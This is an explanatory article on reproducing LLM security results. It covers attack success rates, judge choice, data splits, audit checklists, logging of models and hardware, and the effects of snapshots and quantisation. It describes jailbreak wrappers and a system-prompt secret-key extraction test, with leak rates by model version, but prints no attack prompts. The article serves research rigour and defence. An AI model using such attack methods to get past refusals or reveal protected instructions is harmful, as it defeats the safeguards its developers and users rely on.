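# Reproducibility limits in LLM security research: missing hardware logs, unpublished GPU-hour records and sanitised artefacts

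## What it takes to reproduce an LLM security result

Research on the security of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, covers attacks on the models, defences around them and their use as security tools. Researchers test whether someone can get a model to do what its developer has forbidden, such as write instructions for a crime. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Researchers also build detectors, programs that examine a prompt before it reaches the model and block it if it looks harmful. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) sorts 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences into six topics. Two of these, the security of LLMs and the safety of generative AI, concern the models themselves. The other four use LLMs for older kinds of security work: finding software vulnerabilities,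 repairing them, writing secure code, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs until it fails.

The main result of much LLM security research is a percentage, such as the share of attacks that succeeded or the share of harmful prompts that a detector caught. To check that percentage, a second team has to know how the first team got it.

### From a prompt to a percentage

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a detector that recognises harmful prompts also identifies which ones will succeed. Their core experiment is small enough to follow by hand. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection of test requests, and put each into one of five fixed wrappers, texts meant to stop a model from refusing. They sent the wrapped prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone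 can download. The model answered each prompt with at most 256 tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write, always choosing the most likely next token. A second model, Llama Guard 3, then classified each response as safe or unsafe. It classified 27 of the 100 responses as unsafe, compared with 5 of 100 when the same requests were sent without a wrapper.

The 27% is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful, here Llama Guard 3. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) represent the judge as a function that takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 or 0. They distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response broke a policy, which experimenters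 can rarely consult.

The detector gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, which it computes from the model's internal activity before the model has written anything. Luo and colleagues set the threshold, the score above which the detector blocks a prompt, so that it would block about 5% of harmless prompts. At that threshold, it blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that had failed anyway, and only 4 of the 27 that had succeeded.

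Each request went to the model once here, so attempts and requests come to the same number. Often they do not. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the version of the formula that many papers use when a method may try a request up to K times:

ASR = (number of requests with at least one response that the judge accepts) / (number of requests)

If an attack makes K independent attempts at a request, each succeeding with probability p, and one success is enough, the request counts as a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, that is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90, for the same attack and model. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

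### What the percentage depends on

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tie every result in this field to a combination of model, attack, defence, dataset and judge, each with its settings. They hold that two results are directly comparable only if all of these match. Good evidence supports this strict rule.

Anyone checking a result needs the list of requests, any system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text) and the exact wording of the prompt wrappers, which alone moved Luo and colleagues' figure from 5% to 27%. They also need the exact model version, because a name such as "GPT-4" covers several snapshots, which are fixed versions identified by a dated identifier or a commit hash. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a hate-speech detector whose original paper had said only "GPT-4", and ran it on three snapshots from that family. Accuracy was 88.7%,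 77.2% and 82.5%. The share of hateful posts that the detector caught was 82% on one snapshot and 41% on another.

Decoding settings govern how the model picks each token. The main one is temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, without any attack, and its failure rate was 0% under all three of their judges. They then sent each unchanged request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default, and an LLM judge counted the model as having failed for half of the requests. Hardware and software also matter, though usually less. Small numerical differences between machines can make a model choose a different word.

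The choice of judge can largely determine the measured attack success rate. For one of the eight attack methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared, the rate was 96.0% with a judge that looks for refusal phrases and 2.7% with an LLM judge. They read 50 final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor fulfils it. Reporting which judge was used is not enough, because the results also depend on which prompt the judge receives. Hong and colleagues ran the HarmBench classifier twice on the same saved outputs. It marked 83–94% of them as harmful when it received the full attack prompt with the output, and 3–18% when it received the original request instead.

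Reproducing a detector study also requires its labels and splits. A label records whether a prompt is harmful or benign, and researchers score the detector against it. A split divides the dataset into prompts for training, validation (tuning) and testing. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) divided 35,000 prompts into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for validation and 3,918 for testing. They kept all rewordings of a source prompt in the same part so that no detector would be tested on a near-copy of a prompt it had trained on.

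A detector's score can depend on how the data are split between training and testing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a detector on 18 datasets and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when he held out whole datasets for the test. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures performance on unfamiliar datasets. Even with a fixed split, results can vary by chance in training. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices), and picked the blocking threshold by the same rule each time. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

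A checker therefore depends on artefacts, which are anything released with a paper so that others can check it, such as code, data, model weights, stored outputs and logs. To show that two people hold the same artefact, researchers use a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of a text or file that changes if the content changes. Shire and Kim publish hashes of their split files, so a reader can detect any later change. Luo and colleagues publish one for the locked list of records in the experiment above. A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not that its labels are correct.

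### Three levels of checking

"Reproducing" a result can mean quite different amounts of work, and the levels need different artefacts.

| Level | What the checker does | What it needs | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Derives the paper's numbers again from its stored outputs, without running any model | Verdicts or scores for each item, labels, splits, the rules of calculation | The published numbers follow from the records |
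| Rerun | Runs the same models on the same inputs again and compares the results | Exact prompts, snapshots, decoding settings and judge; hardware and software as close as possible | The procedure yields those records, within some tolerance |
| Replication | Tests the same claim with newly made materials or a new implementation | A precise claim and a description good enough to build from | The claim holds beyond the original prompts and code |

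For the detector study, a full recomputation needs a table of 100 rows, each with an identifier, a score and a verdict, and none of the rows has to contain harmful text. A smaller recomputation is possible from the printed figures alone. If the detector blocked 4 successful attacks and 31 failed ones, it let through 23 successful attacks and 42 failed ones. Harmful output therefore followed 23 of the 65 admitted prompts, or 35.4%, which matches the 0.354 that Luo and colleagues report. Recomputation can catch arithmetic errors, dropped rows and tables that do not match their data. It cannot catch errors made before the records were created, such as responses that the judge misclassified, and it cannot detect invented records.

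A rerun queries the model again. Luo and colleagues reran their own test on a different set of 300 harmful prompts, changing only the batch size, which is the number of prompts the machine processes together. The attack success rate was 20.7% the first time and 21.7% the second, a net difference of about three prompts. They therefore treat one percentage point as measurement noise, and an outsider who got 21.7% would be wrong to report a failed reproduction. Anyone planning a rerun should set this kind of tolerance before seeing the new result.

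A useful step between these two levels is to judge the stored responses again. This requires the text of the responses and a judge model, so it takes more than recomputation, but it does not require running the target model. Luo and colleagues gave their stored responses to a second judge, Qwen3-14B, which agreed with Llama Guard 3 on 87 of the 100 wrapped prompts. Thirteen disagreements are a lot relative to 27 successes. With the second judge, the reversed ranking still held on most of the attacks they tested, which supports the claim better than another run with the first judge would have.

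A replication would need new requests and wrappers, or a detector rebuilt from its description. Luo and colleagues took a step towards this by sending the same prompts to two other models. Mistral-7B gave harmful output on 70 of the 100 wrapped prompts and Qwen2.5-7B on 10. On Llama, a successful attack outscored a failed one in only 22% of pairs, the reversal in the paper's title. The figure was 16% on Qwen and 49% on Mistral, where the score was no better than chance. So the detector failed to pick out successful attacks on both new models, as it had on Llama, but ranked them backwards on only one of the two, Qwen. Recomputing the results or rerunning the Llama experiment could not have shown this. The team, the prompts and the detector's scores stayed the same, so an independent replication remains to be done.

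Failures become harder to interpret as one moves from recomputation to rerun to replication. When a recomputation fails, the fault lies in the tables, the records or the calculation, and someone can usually find it. A rerun may fail because of an error, a missing setting or a change to the model since the original run. If a replication fails, the original claim may be false, or the new materials may differ from the old in a way that matters. For this reason, Luo and colleagues list the changes they made when adapting two published detectors for comparison, and ask readers not to treat the scores as reproductions.

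### The ACM's terms

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society that publishes many of the field's proceedings, awards badges to papers whose artefacts have passed a review, and its terms have become common. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines reproducibility as an independent group obtaining the same result with the authors' own artefacts, and replicability as an independent group obtaining it with artefacts "which they develop completely independently". Repeatability is when the original researchers repeat their own computation, as Luo and colleagues did with the batch size.

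ACM counts both recomputation and rerun as reproducibility when outsiders do them, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone ran a model. Under sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, reviewers at computer systems conferences do a rerun. They run the authors' artefacts on the same or a comparable set-up and check that the results are within an allowed tolerance and consistent with the main claims. The table's definition of replication is a little wider than ACM's replicability. A team that wrote new prompts but used the authors' detector code would be replicating by the table's definition, but for ACM its work would be closer to "Results Reproduced". In sysartifacts' *Badges*, that badge covers results obtained "using, in part, artifacts provided by the author".

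Badges on older ACM papers are easy to misread. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that the society had swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated", on the advice of a standards body, to match the usage of other sciences. ACM did not change the papers that already had badges, so a "Results Replicated" badge on a 2019 paper means what "Results Reproduced" means now.

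### Dangerous inputs and changing models

LLM security research is hard to reproduce partly because, unlike most computing research, it uses prompts and responses that may be dangerous to publish. A prompt that gets one model to explain a weapon may work on the next model too, and the stored response may contain the explanation. JailbreakBench publishes prompts, responses and verdicts, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes that repository, notes a general hesitancy to release such material for fear of misuse. Many authors instead release a sanitised artefact, in which they have deleted, masked or restricted access to the risky text. Luo and colleagues publish code, configurations and aggregate numbers, but withhold the harmful prompts and the responses. They say that others can use the release to check the tables, but that it only describes the experiments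 that need the withheld material.

The other difficulty is that many of the models under test are hosted on a provider's machines, and researchers reach them only over the internet. Evertz and colleagues point out that vendors update such models without changing the name, and most of the papers they surveyed did not identify the model precisely. Vendors also retire old snapshots permanently. Hong and colleagues expect exact replay from models that researchers run themselves, provided that hardware and software stay the same, but describe results from hosted models as "timestamp-anchored measurements". The two difficulties make each other worse, because once a provider has withdrawn a model, the stored prompts and responses are the only evidence of how it behaved, and they are the artefacts that authors have most reason to withhold.

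## Auditing a paper for what it leaves out

Much of the information needed to reproduce an experiment is harmless to publish, such as the dated name of a model, a temperature setting or the number of GPUs in a machine, yet authors often leave it out. An audit finds these gaps before anyone spends money on a rerun. The auditor checks the paper, its appendix and its repository against a fixed list, and asks whether each item is described well enough for a stranger to set up the same experiment.

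The list below starts with the model, because a gap there rules out a rerun however good the other entries are.

| Item | A sufficient entry | An entry that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Hosted model: dated identifier, access route (web page or API, the interface for programs), dates of access. Downloaded model: repository, commit hash, quantisation (how many bits store each weight), any further training | "GPT-4" |
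| Decoding settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, maximum output length, attempts per request, random seeds | "Default settings" |
| Prompts | Exact system prompt, wrapper and request; for withheld text, an identifier and hash for each item | "A standard jailbreak prompt" |
| Judge | Exact model or rule, its own prompt, the text it receives, the score that counts as success, a human check with its size and agreement | "GPT-4 judged the responses" |
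| Data and splits | Dataset version, items dropped and why, a split assignment (a file that records the split item by item) | "A random 80/20 split" |
| Hardware | Type, memory and number of processors; driver and software versions | "A100 GPUs" |
| Computing time | GPU-hours for each experiment (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor allocated for one hour) | "Training took two days" |
| Code and dependencies | Repository at a fixed commit, every library with its version, the command behind each result, a small test example | "Our code is on GitHub" |

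### Where the counts come from

None of the surveys cited here covers all eight items. The closest to the subject is by Evertz and colleagues, who searched eight leading conferences, four in security and four in software engineering, for papers from January 2023 to December 2024. A keyword search found over 1,000 candidates, and they kept the 72 in which an LLM was essential to the main contribution. Two reviewers from a team of fifteen rated each paper independently, then settled their differences. They rated each of nine pitfalls, practices that can mislead readers or stop them from checking a result, as present, partly present, likely present, not present, not applicable or unclear from the text. An auditor can use the same categories to distinguish known gaps from suspected ones.

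Every one of the 72 papers had at least one pitfall fully or partly present. Evertz and colleagues also checked whether the authors had discussed each pitfall, and found that they had in 15.7% of cases. That percentage covers the roughly 260 pitfalls rated at least "likely present", so some of the undiscussed ones are only suspected. Only 38 of the papers study the security or safety of LLMs themselves, and Evertz and colleagues don't report separate counts of each pitfall for that group.

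Reading a paper does not show whether its code works. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the code works for benchmarks, which are public sets of test items that usually come with code for scoring a model. They collected all 31 benchmark papers they could find on three topics from 30 November 2022 to 1 November 2024. Twelve deal with jailbreaks, six with prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read) and thirteen with hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. Hallucination, the largest group, is not security research in the narrow sense. For comparison, the team took 382 other papers on the same topics from four curated reading lists, but did not try to run their code.

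The available counts for settings, hardware and cost come from a neighbouring field. In *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025) examined 177 papers that report experiments with at least one LLM, all from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of ICSE, the leading software engineering conference. The sample extends beyond security and probably overlaps a little with that of Evertz and colleagues, who also searched ICSE.

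### Model identity

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers and found that 53 (73.6%) gave insufficient model details and another 9 (12.5%) did so for some of their models. At most ten papers, therefore, identified every model they used. No other pitfall was present in as many papers as insufficient model details.

Reviewers rated the pitfall "present" if a paper omitted any one of the model identifier, snapshot, commit or quantisation. A paper that named the right repository but not the quantisation counts the same as one that said only "ChatGPT". So 73.6% is the share of papers with any gap in the record, and the share in which the model can't be identified at all must be smaller. The strict rule is reasonable, since the team's own experiments found that changing the snapshot or quantisation can change a result considerably. The reviewers also agreed fairly well on model details. Fleiss'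 kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when raters always agree, was 0.69, against a mean of 0.55 over the nine pitfalls.

None of the 62 papers discussed the gap, which Evertz and colleagues read as a sign of low awareness. They may be right, but the figure would be low anyway, because an author who notices a missing snapshot name can add it, which removes the paper from the count. Authors who suspect that a provider trained its model on their test data can't fix the problem, so they discuss it instead. Excluding the model-identity cases raises the share of pitfalls that authors discussed from 15.7% to about 21%.

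The survey's own appendix is a good example for this entry. It lists each model's snapshot or commit, quantisation, access route and date of access. For OpenAI's models, the quantisation column reads "not disclosed by provider", which is better than a blank because it shows that the authors considered the question. The appendix also accidentally shows why names are not enough. Two rows for an experiment that used CodeLlama and Llama 2 are both labelled "Llama 2 7b", but their commit hashes differ, so a reader can still work out which is which.

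### Decoding settings and prompts

Neither Evertz and colleagues nor Chu and colleagues counted missing decoding settings. In software engineering, Williams and colleagues found that 89 of 177 papers (50.3%) described how they configured text generation. The share rose from 10 of 32 papers in 2023 to 27 of 55 in 2024 and 52 of 90 in 2025. Williams and colleagues seem to have counted papers that gave any such details, so a counted paper may still omit a setting needed for a rerun.

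"Default settings" is a poor entry because defaults differ between programs. Nguyen and colleagues' software had a default temperature of 0.8, while Evertz and colleagues list 1.0 among the defaults for OpenAI's models. A reader in 2026 who wants to know a default from 2023 has to find old documentation, if it still exists.

Evertz and colleagues found "prompt sensitivity" in 23 of 72 papers, rating it present in 13, partly present in 5 and likely present in 5. This pitfall applies to studies that used one fixed prompt for every model, or a prompt too generic for the task. The count does not measure how many authors failed to publish their prompts. The survey's closest measure of that is the "likely present" rating, which reviewers gave when authors did not explain how they had designed their prompts and seemed to have used the same ones throughout.

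An auditor should check that a paper gives its prompts word for word or, where authors withhold them, an identifier and a hash for each. The paper should also say whether every model received the same wording, and why. Williams and colleagues recommend a permanent link to an appendix or repository that holds the prompts, the reasons for them and the model settings. With such a link, authors can't use the usual excuse that the page limit left no room.

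### The judge

Fifteen of the 72 papers in the Evertz survey relied, or probably relied, on unchecked labels from an LLM. The problem affected the whole paper in 8 cases and part of it in 6, and in 1 the reviewers only suspected it. (The survey reports the 8 as 15.3%, but 8 of 72 is 11.1%.) The 72 papers include some in which no LLM labelled anything, so the rate must be higher among papers that do use LLM labels. Authors discussed this pitfall in 9 of the 15 cases, more often than any other pitfall.

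Evertz and colleagues say that a sufficient human check requires several people to label the same sample of outputs. The sample must be large enough to support a statistical estimate, and the paper must report how often the labellers agreed, with confidence intervals. The statement "We manually verified the judge" meets none of these conditions. The auditor should look for the number of outputs, the number of labellers and their agreement with the judge. An agreement rate from an earlier paper is weaker evidence, because that paper may have tested the judge on other models and attacks.

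The entry should also state what the judge's verdict means. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on a yes-or-no outcome. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as an industry standard or a provider's usage policy. If a judge gives scores from 1 to 5 and the paper reports an attack success rate, some score must have been the cut-off for success. Two teams with identical scores can publish different percentages if one counts a 4 as success and the other counts only a 5, and a reader can see this only if both state the cut-off.

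### Data and splits

None of the surveys counts missing split files. Chu and colleagues checked whether the data were available and found that they were for 27 of the 31 benchmark papers (87%). Their criterion was lenient, because a dataset released only in part, for ethical or copyright reasons, still counted as available if the main scripts ran on that part. A repository can therefore pass this test while lacking most of the items behind the published number. Nineteen of the 31 papers (61%) came with a data guide, which explains what the files contain and how to prepare them.

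Leakage, the overlap of test data with what a model saw in training, is harder to audit. Evertz and colleagues rated it at least likely in 47 of 72 papers (65%), but 27 of those ratings were only "likely present". In those cases, the test data had typically been public before the provider finished collecting training data, and nobody outside the company could check whether it was included. The reviewers also agreed poorly on leakage (kappa 0.28). The count is better evidence that outsiders cannot check for leakage than that two thirds of the results are wrong.

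An auditor can check whether the authors addressed contamination, also called leakage. The authors should give the date of the test data and each model's training cut-off, and say what they did about any overlap. In the ICSE sample, 58 of 177 papers (32.8%) discussed contamination as a threat to their results. The share grew from 6 of 32 in 2023 to 38 of 90 in 2025.

A paper should also state the model's token limit and how many items exceeded it, because software often cuts off the rest of a long input without a warning. Evertz and colleagues found signs of such truncation in 24 of 72 papers. Of the 15 papers on detecting software vulnerabilities, 8 used at least one model that reads no more than 512 tokens, and about half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets are longer than that. Rerunning such a study with a longer limit gives the model different inputs, even though the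 data files are identical.

### Hardware and computing time

None of the studies cited here counts how often LLM security papers name their hardware or report GPU-hours. Evertz and colleagues looked for nine pitfalls, but missing hardware details were not among them. Chu and colleagues ran the benchmarks on their own server and did not record whether the original papers had described theirs. The closest evidence is an older review, mentioned by Chu and colleagues, in which a quarter of the 50 systems security papers examined did not clearly state software or platform versions.

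Williams and colleagues do have figures for software engineering.

| What the paper reports | Papers, of 177 |
|---|---|
| Computing environment, such as the type of GPU | 89 (50.3%) |
| Any measure of time | 68 (38.4%) |
| Both environment and time | 36 (20.3%) |
| Cost in money | 18 (10.2%) |
| Amount of input or output, such as tokens | 12 (6.8%) |
| Number of calls to the model | 3 (1.7%) |
| Energy used or carbon dioxide emitted | 0 |

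Applying these rates to LLM security would be a mistake, because they depend on the mix of studies in the sample. An attack study that only queries hosted models has almost no hardware to describe, while a study that trains a detector has much more. Even for software engineering, the rates don't show how completely papers report their compute. "Any measure of time" includes the seconds that a single call took, and a paper that reports both environment and time can still leave out the number of processors.

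It is easy to report compute time without giving the type or number of GPUs. The artefact appendix of Evertz and colleagues gives "5 days compute time" on GPUs for one experiment, but specifies neither. That would be 120 GPU-hours on one GPU and 960 on eight, so a reader cannot tell whether a rerun is affordable. The appendix is otherwise more helpful than most, because it states how much human effort each experiment takes and describes scaled-down versions for people without GPUs.

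If the authors used hosted models, the auditor should look for the number of calls, the tokens sent and received, the price and the dates. Some of these records may be unrecoverable by the time anyone asks. Williams and colleagues surveyed the authors in their sample and received 57 replies. Respondents reported spending between $200 and $50,000 on commercial models in the previous year. Many also mentioned electricity, but none could quantify it, because their institution paid the bill or because they found it hard to measure.

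### Code and its dependencies

Benchmark papers are more likely than other papers to have public code or data. Chu and colleagues found a public repository for 27 of 31 benchmark papers (87%) and 168 of the 382 others (44%). This gap is unsurprising, since a benchmark is of little use if nobody can download it.

Two doctoral researchers then independently tried to run the example scripts of the benchmark repositories on a server with four A100 GPUs. They stopped after four hours if nothing worked. When their results differed, the study counted the better one. These runs and the checks of guides and data took more than 220 person-hours in total.

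The paper's main result is that code from 39% of the 31 papers ran without modification. The abstract calls this a share of repositories, but the 31 papers include some with no code to run. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Papers, of 31 |
|---|---|
| Ran as released | 12 (39%) |
| Ran after the testers changed something | 9 (29%) |
| Did not run within four hours | 3 (10%) |
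| No public repository, or a repository without code | 7 (23%) |

Of the 24 papers that supplied code, half supplied code that ran without changes. That figure is more encouraging than 39%, and more useful to someone who already has a repository open. The paper's claim that 61% of repositories "require modifications before they can run" does not follow from its data, because the 61% includes the papers without code and the three whose code never ran.

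The test was easy to pass in another respect, because "runnable" means only that an example script finished without an error. The testers did not check whether the code produced the numbers in the paper, so a runnable repository can still fail to reproduce them.

Most problems came from mismatched library versions and from file paths that existed only on the author's machine. Five papers (16%) had a flawless installation guide. Four had a guide that worked but gave no version numbers, fourteen had one with problems, and one had no useful guide. Even when the code ran, setting up and finishing the example took about two hours on average. When the team surveyed 42 researchers in the field, 32 said they would spend less than two hours deciding whether a repository was usable.

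A missing version number can undermine comparisons between papers as well as waste time. Version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library changed the commands that programs use to call a model. Of the 27 repositories, 21 use this library. Four of these contain the old commands without saying which version they need, and two mix old and new commands, so no single version can run them. One tester rewrote the calls, while the other added code that imitated the old library or altered the library itself. Both got the benchmarks to run, but with different code. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the two repairs changed any scores, but two papers that claim to have used the same benchmark may have repaired it differently without saying so.

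A sufficient entry names the versions of Python and every library, and includes a short example with its expected output. A container, which packages the program with its whole software environment, is better still, but only one of the benchmark repositories offered one.

Published code also has to stay available. Williams and colleagues found dead artefact links in nine of the 177 LLM papers they examined, including two papers with an availability badge, so the auditor should open every link and note the date. Badges were less common among the LLM papers (33 of 177, or 18.6%) than among the other ICSE papers (213 of 515, or 41.4%).

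Only 2 of the 31 benchmark papers (6%) had a repository with ethical guidance, such as a warning about harmful content or rules for its use. Most of the papers discussed ethics in the text, but people who download the files may never open the paper. Chu and colleagues counted 1,803 plain-text responses in the JailbreakBench archive, 940 of them marked as successful jailbreaks, with no warning and no access control. These responses allow other researchers to judge the attacks again, so a warning label would only partly resolve the complaint.

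An auditor has reason to check a benchmark's code even when the benchmark is widely used. Chu and colleagues measured adoption mainly by citations per day and found that it rose with the prominence of the best-known author (a rank correlation of 0.71 with that author's h-index, a measure of how much others cite a researcher's work). Benchmarks with runnable code had more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004), but those whose code ran only after changes had no significant advantage over those with none. Automated scores for clean, maintainable code showed no significant link to adoption. These are correlations among 31 papers, and the study cannot separate the effect of an author's reputation from that of good work.

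### What a missing entry proves

When an auditor writes "not stated", it means that the paper omits a detail, which doesn't prove that the authors kept no record of it. They may have the snapshot names in a configuration file and the GPU records on a university cluster, and have cut both to fit the page limit. The surveys don't show whether a record was lost or just unpublished, because nobody asked the authors for their files. A reviewer or editor can ask, and should do so before concluding that a result can't be checked. Readers of older papers are less likely to get the files, since students leave and clusters delete their logs.

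The samples are also getting old. The security and safety papers in both surveys date from late 2022 to the end of 2024, and practice may have improved since. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement over time in whether code ran or whether repositories included ethical guidance, but only three of their benchmarks came from the second half of 2024, too few to show a recent change. In software engineering, reporting of generation settings nearly doubled in two years. A figure such as 73.6% is therefore a reason to check whether a 2026 paper gives its model details, but a poor estimate of the chance that they are missing.

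An LLM can save an auditor time by finding the passages that mention a GPU or a temperature, but a person should confirm every detail it reports as missing before that goes into a review. In *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Opritoiu (2026) had a Gemini model check 76 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The model correctly determined whether the experimental settings were reported in 73 papers, but whether the computing resources were reported in only 61. It often marked hardware details as missing when a person had found them. In a separate test with ten papers whose reproducibility checklists falsely claimed that the text gave these details, the model took its evidence from the checklist half the time. Removing the checklist from the file prevented this, but telling the model to ignore it did not.

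## Recording the model, hardware and software of a run

An auditor can find only what someone wrote down. Most entries on the audit list take seconds to record during a run but may take days to establish a year later, if that is still possible. The easiest way to record these details is to have the program write a log each time it starts. The log should describe what the machine loaded, because a configuration file lists only the settings the researchers requested, and the software may have done something else.

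The table lists what to log besides the decoding settings. An inference engine, such as vLLM or Ollama, is the program that loads a model and generates text with it. A chat template supplies the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's text and the model's reply. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its GPUs.

| Field | What to write | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Repository, commit hash, hash of each weight file | The owner can change the files without changing the name |
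| Hosted model | Provider, dated identifier, model name in each response, date and time of each call | An undated name can point to another snapshot next month |
| Quantisation | Bits per weight, method, publisher of the file | Attack success can change several-fold |
| Precision | Number format of the calculations and of stored intermediate results | Each format rounds differently |
| Inference engine | Name, version, special modes, chat template | Two engines can treat the same weight file differently |
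| GPU | Type, memory, number, how the GPUs share the model | Different GPUs can add numbers in a different order |
| Driver and libraries | Driver, CUDA, Python, every package with its version | Other versions may fail to run or give other results |
| Batch size | Prompts per batch, requests sent at once | The batch can change the order of additions |
| Seed | One seed for each random process, and the order in which the code uses it | Nobody can repeat sampled text without it |
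| Request and reply | Item identifier, hash of the exact text sent, token counts, why the reply ended | A wrong prompt or a blocked reply can look like an ordinary result |

The record of a downloaded model needs a commit hash because the model's repository can change. Evertz and colleagues cite Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, which Microsoft updated in June 2024 under the same name and with much better benchmark scores. Microsoft published the scores of both versions and identified the commit, so a reader who has the hash can tell which version a paper used.

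Recording a model's weights isn't enough to identify the model that ran. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran Qwen3-1.7B-Longevity on version 0.30.0 of the inference engine vLLM. The model's configuration file specifies one table of numbers for both reading tokens and scoring the next one, but its weight file contains a separate table for scoring. Version 0.30.0 loads this second table, whereas earlier versions followed the configuration file and discarded it without a warning. Two teams with identical weight files could therefore have run different models, and they could tell only from the engine's version number.

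Precision needs its own entry because a model can use several number formats at once. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran two of their larger models with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, the store of intermediate results for earlier tokens. A log entry of "4-bit" would omit the cache format. Recording the seed may not be enough either, because a seed fixes a sequence of random numbers but not which step of the program uses them. One analysis script by Latif and colleagues uses a single random generator for several confidence intervals in turn, so a reader has to compute them in the same order to get the published values.

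The last row of the table guards against errors that a rerun would repeat. In an earlier experiment with the ageing model, the program sent each question's reference answer to the model as part of the conversation. Repeating the experiment on new questions could not expose the error, because the program sent their answers too. Xu and Chen found it by auditing the inputs, reconciling the prompt-token counts and comparing the results with trivial baselines.

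The reply's status matters most with hosted models, whose providers may block a harmful request before the model answers. Latif and colleagues sent GPT-5.5 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a public safety test. The model returned nothing for 115 of them, and the provider blocked another 96. They counted all 211 as safe, which gives an unsafe rate of 2.5%. Among the 989 replies with text to judge, the rate was 3.0%. Either figure is defensible, but readers couldn't calculate the second from a log that recorded only "safe" and "unsafe".

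### How much the snapshot and the quantisation matter

The hate-speech detector that Evertz and colleagues rebuilt shows how misleading the name "GPT-4" can be. They used labelled posts from X about the COVID-19 vaccine, the attack on the US Capitol and the war in Ukraine. For each topic, they calibrated the detector on the first quarter of the posts and tested it on the second quarter. They gave every snapshot of the model the same instructions.

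| Snapshot | Share of hateful posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that were hateful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 82.1% | 87.1% | 88.7% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41.0% | 95.5% | 77.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 61.5% | 88.1% | 82.5% |

The snapshots seem to apply different criteria for hate. gpt-4-0613 classified one crude insult to an unvaccinated person as hate, while gpt-4.1 classified it as toxic but not hateful because it did not incite violence. The least accurate snapshot was also the most reliable when it flagged a post.

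Evertz and colleagues loosely describe the three as snapshots of GPT-4. In their second experiment, they list gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4.1 is a later model. The 11.5-point range therefore shows how much results could vary for a reader who has only the name "GPT-4" and picks a plausible candidate. It is weaker evidence of how much a single model changes between updates.

The second experiment is better suited to that question. The system prompt contains a secret key and an instruction not to reveal it. An attack succeeds if the key appears in the reply, so no judge model is needed. Evertz and colleagues made 1,000 attempts on each model version, spread evenly over 16 types of attack. The success rate was 4.63% on gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 16.11% on its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. If a paper reported only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers could not tell which of the two versions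 it had tested.

The evidence is weaker for the other OpenAI models. The two GPT-4 snapshots scored 9.56% and 8.05%, and the three GPT-4 Turbo snapshots scored between 1.81% and 2.31%. With 1,000 attempts per snapshot, chance could easily produce gaps of that size. GPT-4o fell from 1.01% to 0.10%, or from roughly ten leaked keys to one.

Evertz and colleagues also played the secret-key game with downloadable models at several levels of quantisation. Some came from Ollama and some from TheBloke, a Hugging Face account that publishes quantised models. (Hugging Face is the main site for sharing model files.) These are the attack success rates at four of the seven levels:

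| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Unquantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that strongly quantised models appear more vulnerable. That fits CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but the 2-bit Llama 2 from Ollama leaked the key least often of all. A low leak rate doesn't prove that a model is safe. Hong and colleagues found that attacks sometimes fail because the model cannot carry out the disguised request, and a model quantised to 2 bits may well have that problem.

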